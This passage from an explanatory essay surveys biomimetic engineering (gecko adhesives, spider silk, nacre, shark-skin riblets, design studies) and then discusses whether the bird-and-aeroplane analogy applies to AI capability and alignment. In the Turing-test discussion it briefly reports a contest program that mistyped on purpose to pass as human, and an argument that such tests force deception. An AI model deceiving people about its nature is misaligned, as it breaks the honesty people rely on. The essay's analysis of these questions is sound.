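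Nobody has yet fully reproduced the finest level. Xu and colleagues report that artificial hairs start sticking to one another as they are made smaller, and that real setae do this much less, possibly because their tips have a three-dimensional structure that artificial versions lack. Moulds also don't last long. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Double‐Sided Wet Etching Strategy for Large‐Area Mushroom‐Shaped Bionic Adhesives*, cite findings that silicon moulds seldom survive 20 uses and that one kind of silicone mould failed after about 40. They instead made moulds by etching holes through stainless steel sheets from both sides. With these they produced adhesive sheets 30 centimetres square that held up to 17.4 newtons per square centimetre and kept 98% of their strength in a vacuum.

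Their sheets resemble a gecko's foot less than the name suggests. The mushroom-shaped tips imitate a beetle's, and the openings in the etching masks were 250 to 500 micrometres wide, more than 800 times the thickness of a gecko's finest branches. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that structures of this type lose much of their grip on rough, dusty or oily surfaces. Moisture is a problem in medical use. *Biocompatible Glues*, a review of surgical adhesives, reports that gecko-type patches fail when wet and have an adhesive strength of only 1.3 newtons per square centimetre.

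Companies have responded by choosing jobs with clean, smooth surfaces. On perfectly smooth glass, one square centimetre of Schunk's Adheso robot gripper can lift a kilogram, according to Plastics Technology's *Gripper Technology Mimics Gecko Feet to Grab Smooth Surfaces with no Smudges*. That is about the strength of a gecko's toe. FANUC America's product sheet, *geCKo Materials Dry Adhesive (gMDA)*, lists a slightly higher strength for a rival material, 12 newtons per square centimetre, and a life of up to 120,000 uses on "smooth or semi-smooth materials". The rival maker's new products in October 2025 included a tool for handling semiconductor wafers and a gripper for glass and solar panels, as O'Kane (2025) reported in *2024’s Startup Battlefield runner-up geCKo Materials reveals four new products*. ISS National Lab's *Addressing the Problem of Space Debris With an Orbital Tow Truck* describes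 robotic arms that use a gecko-type adhesive to catch debris in orbit, where suction cannot work. Unlike geckos, which cannot choose their surfaces, these products still cannot climb a dusty wall.

### Artificial silk and spider silk

Silkworms and spiders store silk as a liquid and turn it into a solid thread as it leaves the body. The first makers of artificial silk copied little more than this idea. In 1884 the French inventor Hilaire de Chardonnet patented a fibre made by dissolving treated cellulose, the main substance of plant cell walls, and forcing the liquid through fine holes. His early fabric was dangerously flammable, but safer cellulose fibres followed and became known as rayon. Rayon shines like silk but contains none of the protein that silk is made of.

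Nylon is chemically closer to silk, because its chains are held together by amide groups, the same links that join the amino acids of a protein. Wallace Carothers's team at the American company DuPont first made it in 1935 by joining two kinds of simple molecule in long alternating chains. The chemists did not try to reproduce silk's sequence of amino acids. They discovered that pulling a solid fibre to several times its length lines up the chains and makes the fibre much stronger. Nylon stockings went on sale across the United States in 1940 and soon displaced silk ones.

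Spider silk is a more ambitious target because of its toughness, the energy it absorbs before it breaks. The dragline, the thread a spider hangs from, is weaker than Kevlar, the fibre in many bulletproof vests, but it stretches about ten times as far. In 1999, John Gosline and colleagues put its toughness at 160 megajoules per cubic metre, against 50 for Kevlar. Runs of the amino acid alanine in its proteins pack into tiny, strong crystals, and looser regions between them let the thread stretch.

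Biologists can copy the genes for spider silk proteins into other organisms, but the resulting proteins still have to be spun into fibre. In the spider, a concentrated protein solution flows down a long, narrowing duct, where it becomes more acidic, loses water and exchanges some salts for others. The pull on the thread lines up the proteins before they lock together. If they lock together too early, the duct clogs, and if they line up badly, the thread is weak.

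An experiment on silkworms separates the effect of the spinning process from that of the protein. Zhengzhong Shao and Fritz Vollrath reported in 2002 that when they drew silk steadily from silkworms that could not move their heads, it was stronger than the silk the worms spun themselves, and at higher speeds it approached spider silk. The worms' genes had not changed, so even a perfect copy of a protein's sequence doesn't determine how good the fibre will be.

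Attempts to make spider silk have used very different combinations of protein and process:

| Fibre | Strength (megapascals) | Toughness (megajoules per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural dragline of a garden spider | 1,100 | 160 |
| Nylon | 950 | 80 |
| Kevlar | 3,600 | 50 |
| Short spider-type protein, spun by a change in acidity (2017) | 162 | 45 |
| Very long spider-type protein, spun from a strong solvent (2018) | 1,030 | 114 |
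| Spider protein spun by silkworms (2023) | 1,299 | 319 |

Marlene Andersson and colleagues made the 2017 fibre. They imitated the drop in pH along the spider's duct, which let them spin from water, but their protein was much shorter than a spider's. Christopher Bowen and colleagues, at Washington University in St Louis, made the 2018 fibre from a protein of roughly natural length or longer, which they had assembled themselves and spun using chemicals that spiders don't use. The fibre's toughness varied greatly between samples, with a standard deviation of 51. Because the proteins differed as well as the spinning methods, these results don't show that imitating the duct is useless. A fair comparison would spin the same protein both ways.

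Junpeng Mi and colleagues in China made the 2023 fibre by using gene editing to put a spider protein into silkworms. The silkworms spun it with their own glands, so the team didn't have to build a spinning machine. Silkworm ducts are similar enough to a spider's to produce a fibre tougher than the natural dragline in the table. This method copied the spider's spinning process well because another animal did the spinning. Farmers also already know how to raise silkworms.

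Commercial results have been modest. The Canadian company Nexia bred goats that produced spider silk protein in their milk. In 2002 its researchers reported fibres made from protein grown in mammalian cells, which were about as tough as dragline silk but weaker. Its promised "BioSteel" never became a commercial fibre. The American company Bolt Threads sold 50 ties made of spider-type silk in 2017, and later turned to selling silk protein as a cosmetics ingredient. The Japanese company Spiber wanted to make coats, but spider silk shrinks drastically when wet, which may be useful in a web but makes it unsuitable for clothing. By the time Spiber sold 50 parkas in 2019, it had redesigned the protein to prevent the shrinkage and was no longer trying to reproduce spider silk exactly.

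### Mother-of-pearl

Mother-of-pearl, or nacre, lines the shells of abalone and many other molluscs. About 95% of its weight is aragonite, a brittle form of calcium carbonate, yet nacre is hard to break. By some estimates, breaking it takes as much as 3,000 times the energy needed to break the mineral alone, although estimates vary greatly with the method of measurement.

The mineral in nacre forms flat tablets about half a micrometre thick and several micrometres wide. The animal stacks them like bricks, with very thin layers of protein and chitin (the material of insect shells) in between. A crack runs straight through a plain crystal, but in nacre it soon meets a soft layer and turns along it, so it has to travel much further to cross the shell. The tablets also slide slightly before they separate. This uses energy, because their rough faces rub together and stretched strands of protein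 hold the two sides of the crack. Because each tablet moves only a little, the damage spreads over a large region rather than concentrating at one point.

Engineers can use weak layers to deflect cracks without using any of the mollusc's ingredients. In 1990 William Clegg and colleagues coated thin sheets of silicon carbide, a hard ceramic, with graphite, pressed them into a stack and heated them. Breaking the stack took more than 100 times as much energy as breaking a solid block. The stack was a very loose copy of the shell, because its sheets were continuous and far thicker than a mollusc's tablets.

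Etienne Munch and colleagues came closer to the brick structure in 2008. They froze a mixture of water and aluminium oxide powder from one side, so that growing plates of ice pushed the powder into layers between them. After removing the ice, they pressed the layers into bricks and filled the gaps with the plastic used in Plexiglas. Breaking the result took more than 300 times as much energy as breaking its ingredients. The bricks were still roughly ten times as thick as nacre's tablets.

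In 2014 Florian Bouville and colleagues left out the soft material. They used freezing to line up small plates of aluminium oxide, then pressed and heated them with a little glassy material between the plates. The composite's resistance to a growing crack reached 22 MPa√m, compared with about 4 for ordinary aluminium oxide. The energy needed to extend a crack rises with the square of this number, so it was about thirty times higher for the composite. The composite also kept its properties at 600°C, a temperature that would destroy both nacre's protein and Munch's plastic.

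The layered principle worked with several sets of ingredients, so these experiments support it more strongly than a single copy would. They have led to few products so far, because freezing thick pieces evenly is slow and engineers already have tough metals and fibre composites for most jobs. Other animals' armour may offer designs for narrower uses. The New York Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made an artificial version of the layers in a mantis shrimp's club, the limb it uses to smash shells. Microscopic silica beads fired at 1,000 miles an hour (1,600 km/h) dented the material without cracking it, and the researchers suggest that it could shield spacecraft from tiny meteoroids.

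### Shark skin and riblets

The scales of fast sharks carry fine ridges that run roughly along the flow. Similar ridges on machines, called riblets, reduce friction in turbulent flow, where small swirls near the surface bring fast-moving fluid down against it. The ridges hinder the sideways motion of these swirls and keep the largest out of the valleys between ridges, so only the tips meet the fast fluid. If the ridges are too far apart, the swirls enter the valleys and the extra surface area increases friction.

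The best spacing depends mainly on the speed $v$ and the kinematic viscosity $\nu$. At the high Reynolds numbers of large bodies it is very roughly

$$s \approx \frac{450\,\nu}{v}$$

For an airliner at cruising height, with a speed of 230 metres per second and a kinematic viscosity of $3.9\times10^{-5}$ m²/s, this gives a best ridge spacing of about 76 micrometres. Seawater has a kinematic viscosity nearly 40 times lower, so a shark swimming at about 6 metres per second would need the same spacing, which is within the range found on fast sharks. The ridges don't need to be enlarged for an airliner because the swirls next to its skin are not much larger than those next to a shark's. For a shark cruising at 1 metre per second, the best spacing would be nearly half a millimetre, much wider than that of its actual ridges, so they would reduce drag very little.

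In 1997, Dietrich Bechert and colleagues reduced friction by 9.9% in laboratory channels, using thin upright blades that look little like shark scales. An aircraft gains much less. Friction causes only about half of an airliner's drag in cruise, so even riblets as effective as Bechert's, covering the whole surface, would reduce total drag by about 5%. Real films have blunter ridges, and airlines can't cover windows, sensors or every part of the wings. AeroSHARK, a film developed by Lufthansa Technik and the chemical company BASF, has ridges about 50 micrometres in size and saves around 1% of a Boeing 777's fuel. That saving is worthwhile because the aircraft burns thousands of tonnes a year.

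The idea for these ridged surfaces came only partly from sharks. At NASA in the 1970s, Michael Walsh and Leonard Weinstein tested surfaces with small lengthwise fins to disturb turbulence near a wall. The German palaeontologist Wolf-Ernst Reif was studying the ridges on shark scales at about the same time, and the two lines of work later came together. The example of shark skin probably encouraged the research and certainly influenced the product's name, but researchers found the best dimensions by taking measurements in channels and wind tunnels.

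Swimsuits are a clearer failure. Speedo marketed its Fastskin fabric as an imitation of shark skin. In 2012 Johannes Oeffner and George Lauder attached different skins to a flapping robotic foil and measured how fast it propelled itself. Flexible foils of real shark skin swam on average 12.3% faster than the same foils after the researchers sanded off the scales' outer parts. The Speedo fabric gave no consistent benefit. Besides reducing drag, real scales may help a bending body produce thrust, which a drag test on a flat plate would miss. A swimsuit that copied the ridges' appearance could easily have lost both effects.

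### Growing a structure and manufacturing one

Partial copies of these materials often disappoint, mainly because the originals are hierarchical, with small parts making up larger parts that have their own functions. In a gecko's foot, the tips provide the attraction, the branches stop the tips from clumping, the flexible hairs and flaps bring the tips into contact with uneven surfaces, and the tendons spread the load. A copy of the tips alone works on clean glass. Each added level makes the pad useful on more surfaces, but it must also fit the levels above and below it.

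An animal builds all the levels at once, with cells working in parallel throughout the tissue. A factory usually needs a different process for each level, and the processes that make the smallest parts tend to be slow. A square centimetre of tokay toe pad has about 1.4 million setae. If each carries 200 tips, a machine that made a thousand tips a second, one after another, would need more than three days to cover that area. Ji and colleagues cite this kind of point-by-point writing as a method with excellent detail but low output. Moulds are faster because they form every part at once, but they can only make shapes that can be removed from the mould.

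The manufacturing process therefore influences what is worth copying. Heat bends nylon into hooks, ice sorts powder into layers, and steel sheets can stamp out large posts but not branching hairs. In each case the engineers kept the part of the natural design that a cheap process could produce. Whether that part was enough depended on the job, and they had to test it to be sure.

A closer copy may require living machinery, such as the silkworms used to make spider silk. Michael Mayer, a biophysicist at the University of Fribourg, is trying to build soft batteries modelled on eels' electric organs, which contain thousands of stacked layers of cells. His prototypes are bendable gels shaped like contact lenses, and he hopes one day to add the proteins that eels use to move charged atoms. He told The New York Times that making the whole system work as it does in the fish was "right now beyond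 our reach".

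## Surveys of biomimetic products and experiments on designers

Velcro and the Wrights' aeroplane are famous because they worked, and most lists of biomimetic inventions are also biased towards successes. The New York Times article that tells the story of Velcro covers eight, including a high-speed train with a nose like a kingfisher's beak and turbine blades with knobs like those on a humpback whale's flippers. Some are still laboratory prototypes, but none is an abandoned project.

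A list like this can't show how often copying an organism works. Suppose a magazine lists 30 successful products, of which 10 copy an organism closely and 20 use only a principle. Principle extraction looks twice as good. But a success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and the magazine has counted only successes. Here are two possible histories behind the same list:

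| | Successes | Attempts (history A) | Success rate (A) | Attempts (history B) | Success rate (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copying | 10 | 40 | 25% | 200 | 5% |
| Principle extraction | 20 | 160 | 12.5% | 160 | 12.5% |

In history A, close copying is twice as likely to succeed, and in history B it is less than half as likely. Distinguishing the two histories requires counting the failures.

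### How similar are biological and technical solutions?

The best-known number in the field comes from counting solutions rather than projects. The count relies on TRIZ, a Russian problem-solving system invented by Genrich Altshuller, who treated technical problems as conflicts in which improving one thing makes another worse. For example, a thicker wall is stronger but heavier. TRIZ has a table with the same 39 engineering parameters along both sides. An engineer looks up the parameter to improve and the one that would get worse, and finds a few of 40 "inventive principles" to try, such as dividing an object into separate parts.

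Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, asked whether organisms resolve conflicts in the same way as technology. According to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*, their material covered 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions. They sorted problems and solutions into six fields (substance, structure, energy, space, time and information) so that they could compare the principles biology and technology use to resolve the same kind of conflict. The similarity was only 12%. The largest difference was in the use of energy. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports their finding that technology solves problems by using energy about 60% of the time, compared with 5% for biology, which relies more on arranging a few materials into elaborate structures.

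The 12% depends heavily on how the researchers classified things. Altshuller's principles came from engineering, but *A theoretical basis for biomimetics*, by Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues, lists them with biological examples. Organisms and engineers therefore seem to share many principles, and the low figure mostly reflects which ones they apply to which conflicts. The researchers also had to decide what conflict an organism is resolving. *Putting Biology into TRIZ*, also by Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues, explains that each biological function is linked to others at every level from the cell to the ecosystem, and that they had to break this up into "engineering-like chunks", so a gecko's foot, for example, could be counted as one chunk or four.

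The 12% figure should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose that for some conflict the biological and technical tables each list five of the 40 principles, picked at random. On average they will share $5 \times 5/40 = 0.625$ principles, or 12.5% of each list. With ten principles in each list, the overlap by chance would be 25%. If each table gave one of the six fields for each conflict, they would agree by chance about 17% of the time. So 12% might mean that the two sets of solutions are practically unrelated, or that they are somewhat more alike than chance would predict, depending on the length of the lists.

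I would therefore not rely on the exact number, but the general finding that organisms and engineers often resolve similar conflicts differently is plausible and fits Vogel's observations. An engineer can't tell from this finding whether organisms are a good source of new ideas or their solutions seldom transfer.

### Counting products, projects and patents

*Biomimetics and its tools* (Wanieck, Fayemi and colleagues, 2017) gives figures from BioM, a database of 303 biomimetic cases. Of these, 28% were on sale, 60% were in development, 8% were concepts and 2%, or about six cases, were discontinued. That is implausibly few failures, so most probably never got into the database.

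South Korea offers a better denominator because its government keeps a register of the research it funds. Na and Kim (2025), in *Trends in National R&D Projects on Biomimetics in South Korea*, searched the register for words such as "biomimetic" and "nature-inspired" and found 5,202 projects from 2009 to 2023. Of these, 326, or about 6%, had led to a commercial product, and most of the products were still at an early stage on the market.

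The Korean rate is less than a quarter of BioM's, but the two samples differ too much to show whether Korean engineers are worse at biomimetics. The Korean register includes projects that nobody outside the laboratory had heard of, which BioM would have missed. Much of the Korean money also went to basic research at universities, which often isn't meant to produce anything for sale. Na and Kim had no matching figure for projects that did not copy organisms, so we can't tell whether 6% is low.

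Some of the Korean projects had not had enough time to reach the market. In *What Do We Learn from Good Practices of Biologically Inspired Design* (2019), Chirazi, Wanieck and colleagues looked at 23 products that had. The 8 that began with a technical problem took an average of 5.5 years from concept to sale. The 15 that began with an organism took an average of 6.8 years, and one of them took 23 years. These averages are probably too low because they leave out slow projects that were still unfinished. A Korean project that began in 2020 would have had to be unusually fast to be on sale by 2023.

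The counts also depend on what people call biomimetic. More than a third of the Korean projects were about tissue engineering, drug delivery or drug screening, where "biomimetic" often means that a material behaves like living tissue. By contrast, Bae (2023) removed pharmaceutical compositions from the patent count in *Biomimicry Industry and Patent Trends*, along with fishing lures shaped like animals and other irrelevant results. This left 940 of the 8,278 results from a search of South Korean, US, Japanese and European patent documents from 1975 to 2021. Bae also left out China, whose patents were so numerous that they would have dominated the comparison. The 940 include applications that patent offices rejected or inventors withdrew, so they measure interest in biomimetics better than success.

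None of these figures separates close copies from extracted principles, and the usual definition of "biomimetic" makes the two harder to separate. Wanieck and colleagues explain that a product counts as biomimetic only if its designers analysed the function of a biological system, abstracted a model from it and applied the model without using the organism itself. A faithful copy that nobody understood would fail this test, and so would spider silk spun by silkworms. A survey that followed the definition strictly would find almost only extracted principles, because the definition excludes most of the alternatives.

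### What researchers choose to copy

Surveys are more reliable about where engineers look for ideas. In *Overlooked sources of inspiration in biomimetic research*, Zhang, Baeckens and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to read the titles, keywords and abstracts of 74,359 publications, and found an identifiable biological model in 28,333 of them. Most of these named only a broad group, such as insects, and those that named species covered only 1,604 in total. About a third of the species mentions were of humans.

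Fewer than 9% of the publications with a biological model had more than one, and fewer than 2% used any of the terms "comparative", "convergence" or "parallel evolution". This is a missed opportunity if Polašek is right that convergence between distant lineages is good evidence of a physical constraint. Someone who studies a single species can't easily distinguish the features that contribute to a function from accidents of ancestry.

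### Typical errors

For *Problem-Driven and Solution-Based Design* (2008), Helms, Vattam and colleagues observed 45 students working on nine projects in a Georgia Tech course. Each team had one biologist and several engineers, and had to choose a problem, find organisms that might help and work out a design.

One student team chose abalone shell before it had a problem to solve, then decided to design a bulletproof vest. The students also considered spider silk, lobster shell, rhino horn and bone, but dropped each at the first difficulty, even when abalone shell had the same difficulty. They kept the shell's own ingredients, calcium carbonate and protein, throughout. They eventually calculated that the vest would be a hundred times too weak to stop a bullet and ten times as heavy as one made of Kevlar. Helms and colleagues suggest that the students could have described the shell as a tightly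 bonded composite of alternating flexible and rigid layers. That description leaves the designer free to choose other materials, as the makers of layered ceramics did.

A second team did move beyond its first idea. It wanted to design clothing that would keep the wearer at a steady temperature, and began with beehives, where wax stores heat as it melts and releases it as it sets. At first the students considered only fabrics containing wax, but then they realised that the clothing would also have to move heat around the body. Wood storks and arctic wolves do this with their blood. The students copied this function using heat-conducting fibres instead of a fluid.

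Six of the nine teams concentrated on an organism's structure or materials, including all four that started from an organism but only two of the five that started from a problem. This seems to illustrate the risk of choosing an organism before knowing what problem it could help solve, but the sample is tiny. If chance alone decided which six teams copied structure, all four organism-first teams would be among them about 12% of the time. The teams also chose their own projects, and nobody built the designs, so the study can't show that the structural copies would have worked less well in general.

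*Biologically inspired design*, a later account of the same course, reports that students regularly defined problems vaguely, paired them with unsuitable organisms, used biological solutions without adapting them and misapplied analogies. *Biologically Inspired Design in Introductory High School Engineering Design Courses* (2024) describes similar trouble among 52 younger students, who tended to fixate on their first ideas during a seven-week course. Neither course had a comparison group that designed without biological models, so some of these errors may be common among beginners in any kind of design.

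### Experiments with biological examples

Experiments can separate the effect of a biological example from the habits of beginners. In *The effects of biological examples in idea generation*, Wilson, Rosen and colleagues (2010) showed some participants biological examples during a design task, showed others examples of human engineering, and gave a third group no examples. Seeing biological examples made participants' ideas more novel without reducing their variety. Engineered examples did reduce variety, but the biological examples had no advantage over them in novelty.

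An engineered example may narrow people's thinking because it already looks like an answer, whereas an animal first has to be translated into a design. This is compatible with what happened to the abalone team, who had picked their own organism and spent a semester on it, while Wilson's participants only had to come up with ideas.

Novelty, variety and quality are separate measures. Novelty is how unusual an idea is among all the ideas in the experiment, and variety is how much one person's ideas differ from each other. A common novelty score is

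$$10 \times \frac{T-C}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total number of ideas and $C$ is the number that use the same solution. If only one idea out of 50 proposes a vest made of abalone shell, it scores 9.8 out of 10, and the bullet doesn't come into it. Quality is meant to cover whether the idea would work, but in most such experiments judges rate it from sketches and descriptions.

Other results are less encouraging. Fu and colleagues found in 2013 that examples from distant fields led to less novel and lower-quality ideas than examples from nearby ones. Simply telling people to think about nature may not help much either. *Bio inspired ideation lessons from teaching design to engineering students* cites a 2012 experiment by Glier and colleagues in which novice designers using this directed method did not perform significantly differently from novices with no formal method.

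Newer experiments tend to compare tools. In the *BioSpark* (2025) user study, each participant worked on two design problems, one with an AI system that suggests biological mechanisms and helps to apply them, and one with ChatGPT and AskNature, an online catalogue of biological solutions. Using the same people in both conditions removes differences in talent between groups. But participants had access to biological examples in both conditions, so the comparison can't show whether they would have done better without any.

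### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared copying an organism closely with extracting a principle from it on the same problem. To do so, researchers would have to give designers the same problem and organism, randomly assign some to copy closely and others to extract a principle, and test what they built.

The closest experiments varied how biological phenomena were described to designers. *Effects of Abstraction on Selecting Relevant Biological Phenomena for Biomimetic Design* reports two in which researchers replaced biological nouns with more general words, as one might replace "kingfisher" with "bird", to see whether designers would then choose analogies for the underlying strategy and pay less attention to familiar organisms. This tests an early step in extracting a principle from biology, but designers who choose a better analogy may still build a machine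 that works poorly.

The common advice to extract principles therefore rests on physical theory, historical cases and observations like those at Georgia Tech. I think the advice is good where the scale or materials change, since the physics is well understood. In other cases it is much less certain, and close copies sometimes work. Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, writes that an endoscope for use inside the skull can be derived "with little change" from the tube through which a wood wasp lays its eggs.

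A direct test would be expensive. If one approach succeeded 10% of the time and the other 20%, researchers would need about 200 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing several versions of one device that differ only in how much of the organism they reproduce costs less. Shao and Li's group did this in simulation with one-level and two-level gecko pads.

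## Whether lessons about wings and materials apply to minds and values

In debates about AI, people have mostly used an analogy to flight in place of the missing experiments, but the history of aviation can't show whether minds are like wings in the ways that matter. The argument is that people failed to fly while they imitated birds and succeeded once they understood aerodynamics, so they should build intelligent machines by studying intelligence instead of copying brains. This history is also only half right, since Wilbur Wright believed he got his method of balance from buzzards.

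### The bird and the aeroplane since 1967

An early version of the argument comes from a 1967 lecture by the British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes (1968) on machines that would assemble products in factories. He argued that animals and machines consist of entirely different materials and work on quite different principles, and that engineers who took inspiration from animals had usually been misled. His example was the flapping flying machine. He expected assembly robots to resemble machine tools more than fingers and thumbs. His point about materials is sound, but one example doesn't show that such engineers were usually misled.

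In his 1982 book on vision, David Marr argued that nobody could explain perception by studying only neurons, just as nobody could explain how birds fly by studying only feathers. Someone who knows aerodynamics can see why feathers and wings have the shapes they do. Marr wanted engineers to work out what a system computes and why before studying its neurons.

The best-known comparison between artificial flight and AI is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. They write that artificial flight succeeded when the Wrights and others stopped imitating birds and learned about aerodynamics (a later edition also mentions wind tunnels). They add that aeronautical engineers don't define their goal as building machines that fly enough like pigeons to fool other pigeons. They are joking about the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell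 it from a person.

Russell and Norvig claim both that imitating an organism is a poor way to build a machine and that likeness to the organism is the wrong measure of success. An engineer can reject the first claim and accept the second, for instance by building a flapping robot and judging it by how long it hovers.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford worked out the comparison in most detail. They likened psychology to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering and computer science to aerodynamics. They argued that a program that had to pass as human would be forced into pointless deceptions, because it would have to hide any ability that people lack. One winner of a contest based on the Turing test sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford compared this to gluing a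 beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

They are fairer to the early imitators than most people who use the analogy. They write that when nobody knew how birds flew, it made sense to copy as much as possible, if only to find out which parts were essential, since even the beak might have been needed for stability. They are less reliable on the curved wing. They say nobody discovered it in nature because real wings are too complicated, but Lilienthal got his curved surfaces from birds.

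The analogy also appears in arguments about when powerful AI will arrive. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the idea that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency show that AI will be hard to build. Even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for powerful AI, he argued, natural selection would still favour a smaller brain full of special-purpose parts, like ours. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances.

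In terms of probability, let $B$ be the observation that the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid B)}{P(\text{hard}\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid\text{easy})}{P(B\mid\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}$$

If $B$ is 98% likely when AI is easy and 99% likely when it is hard, someone who was 50% confident that AI is easy should drop only to 49.7%. Kokotajlo says that to make a better argument, a sceptic has to name a property of the brain, show that powerful AI needs it, and show that engineers won't find a way to produce it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training.

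His positive evidence is a graph showing that engine power per unit of weight reached the level of bird muscle at about the time people first flew. He guessed this before collecting the data, which counts in its favour, although he couldn't find figures for many early engines. He calls the case weak evidence and asks for a wider study of attempts to build machines that do what organisms already do. His argument removes one reason for thinking that no simple design for a mind exists, but it doesn't show that one does.

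*When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, by Soumya Banerjee, applies the analogy to newer systems. Its examples of success without human-like reasoning are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and GPT-style language models. Two of these are awkward examples of independence from people because, although they don't copy the brain's structure, they learned a great deal from what people produced. The first AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and language models learn from human text.

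### Birds that doubt aeroplanes

Other writers have reversed the comparison in satire. Boing Boing (2010) reported on a piece by the web comic Dresden Codak in which learned birds deny that artificial flight is possible. They define flight as "powered, feathered locomotion through the air through the use of flapping wings", which excludes all aeroplanes. In 2022 Alexey Guzey published a similar piece, written partly by an early language model. It complains that no plane has thrown a goat off a cliff and eaten it, as an eagle can, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can, and concludes that most bird jobs are safe.

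Guzey's observations are mostly true, and the joke works because they don't matter. People wanted aircraft to carry passengers and cargo quickly, and they knew this without studying eagles, so they can dismiss the goat. Similar complaints about an AI system are not obviously silly. Somebody might object that it has never kept a promise it would have benefited from breaking, or noticed that a guest was embarrassed and changed the subject. Some of these complaints may be as irrelevant as the goat, but deciding which ones requires asking people what they care about.

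Another online essay accepts the aviation story but draws the opposite lesson, that planes are more like birds than like blimps. In this comparison, blimps stand for hand-written programs, such as the chess programs of the 1990s, and planes stand for neural networks. Planes needed wings but not feathers, and the essay predicts that networks of simple connected units will play the role in intelligence that wings play in flight. The comparison is useful because it shows that engineers can copy some parts of an organism and leave out others. But people could be confident that the wing was the important part only once they had a theory of lift. Identifying the equivalent part of the brain in advance is much harder, and a part that is essential for reasoning might contribute nothing to decency.

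### What an analogy needs in order to work

The similarity between birds and planes supports some inferences and not others. A wing tilted too steeply loses lift because the air stops following its upper surface. This happens to both birds and planes, so a pilot can learn something about stalling from a bird. A blimp floats because it is lighter than the air it displaces, so it can't stall this way. Planes are more like blimps than birds in having engines, cabins and passengers, but none of those affects stalling.

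Philosophers have tried to say in general what separates a good analogical inference from a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains why counting similarities is not enough. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "has the same length as" among lines obey the same logical rules, but if swans of the same colour tend to flock together, that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

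Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for an argument by analogy in 1966. The two things compared must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the second thing must not be known to lack anything essential to the first. For example, scientists once reasoned about heat as though it were a fluid, and on Hesse's account they had to stop when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

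Hesse's requirements for arguments by analogy are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that lightning too would be attracted by metal points, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha's later account keeps the most useful part of Hesse's. Under his account, an analogy needs a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the inferred feature, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. If the two cases differ in a critical way, the inference fails, however many similarities remain.

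For the flight analogy, then, the familiar case has to explain why engineers could discard so much of the bird and still succeed. The history of aviation suggests three reasons, and they hold to different degrees for AI:

| Why engineers could drop the bird's form | Flight | Capability of AI | Alignment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could measure success without the organism | Yes, as lift, speed or range | Often, as a correct proof or a working program | Seldom, because people have to judge |
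| They could find out what produces success | Yes, from wind tunnels and aerodynamics | Partly, and mostly by trial and error | Very little so far |
| Failures showed quickly | Within seconds | Usually | Sometimes only in situations that nobody has tried |

The inference to capability looks reasonable. Its weak point is the second row, because computer science can't yet predict what a mind will do the way aerodynamics predicts lift, regardless of the roles Hayes and Ford assign to the two sciences. Trial and error can make up for much of this as long as the builder can measure the result. For example, marine engineers made serviceable propellers by rules of thumb.

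The inference to alignment is much worse because it is weak in every row. But the failure of the analogy between lift and values isn't evidence that we must copy brains to get values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a good analogy often shows only that an idea deserves a test, and Franklin ended his own argument by analogy with "Let the experiment be made."

### Humans as part of the specification

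The most important difference, shown in the first row of the table, is that people could state the problem of flight without referring to birds, which were one solution to it. The equation for lift has terms for the air's density, the speed and the wing, but none for birds. If every bird had died out before 1900, the Wrights could still have checked whether their glider carried its weight.

Marr used a cash register to illustrate a well-stated problem. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods shouldn't change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying something and returning it should leave the customer with the money he started with. These four rules are enough to define addition, so anyone can check a new cash register against them without having seen an old one.

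The lift of an aircraft can be defined without reference to any organism, but how well an AI system is aligned depends on what humans value. Nobody has a formula for human values or a list of rules that captures them. People can name some rules, such as not torturing and keeping promises, but the rules conflict and have exceptions, and when people argue about an exception they appeal to other people's reactions. Designers can learn about human values only from human beings, who are therefore part of the specification as well as an example of a solution. For the same reason, it matters what people think of a machine that is supposed to serve them, whereas an aircraft designer can ignore what pigeons think of an aeroplane.

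*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* warns that the analogy between flight and intelligence may mislead, because flight obeys well-understood physical laws while intelligence is bound up with goals, values and contexts. It also suggests that AI which reasons in ways people can follow may be easier to align. That is a benefit of human-likeness, but it is separate from having good values, since an embezzler's reasoning can also be easy to follow.

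The case for copying brains more closely needs the further premise that nobody knows which facts about people would be enough to specify their values. The wearer's body is part of the specification for a suit, but a tailor can make one that fits without copying the body, using wool and a dozen measurements, because tailors know which measurements matter.

A small calculation shows what can go wrong without that knowledge. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every situation a machine could meet, which gives $2^{10}=1024$ situations, and a value system labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. If people have given their verdict on 1,000 of them, 24 remain, and

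$$2^{24}\approx 16.8\text{ million}$$

different value systems agree with everything people have said. They disagree only about the untested situations. A faithful copy of whatever produces human verdicts would give the human verdict on those too, without anyone having to understand how. This is also the basis of the hope, which Bostrom has discussed, that an emulated brain would inherit its original's values.

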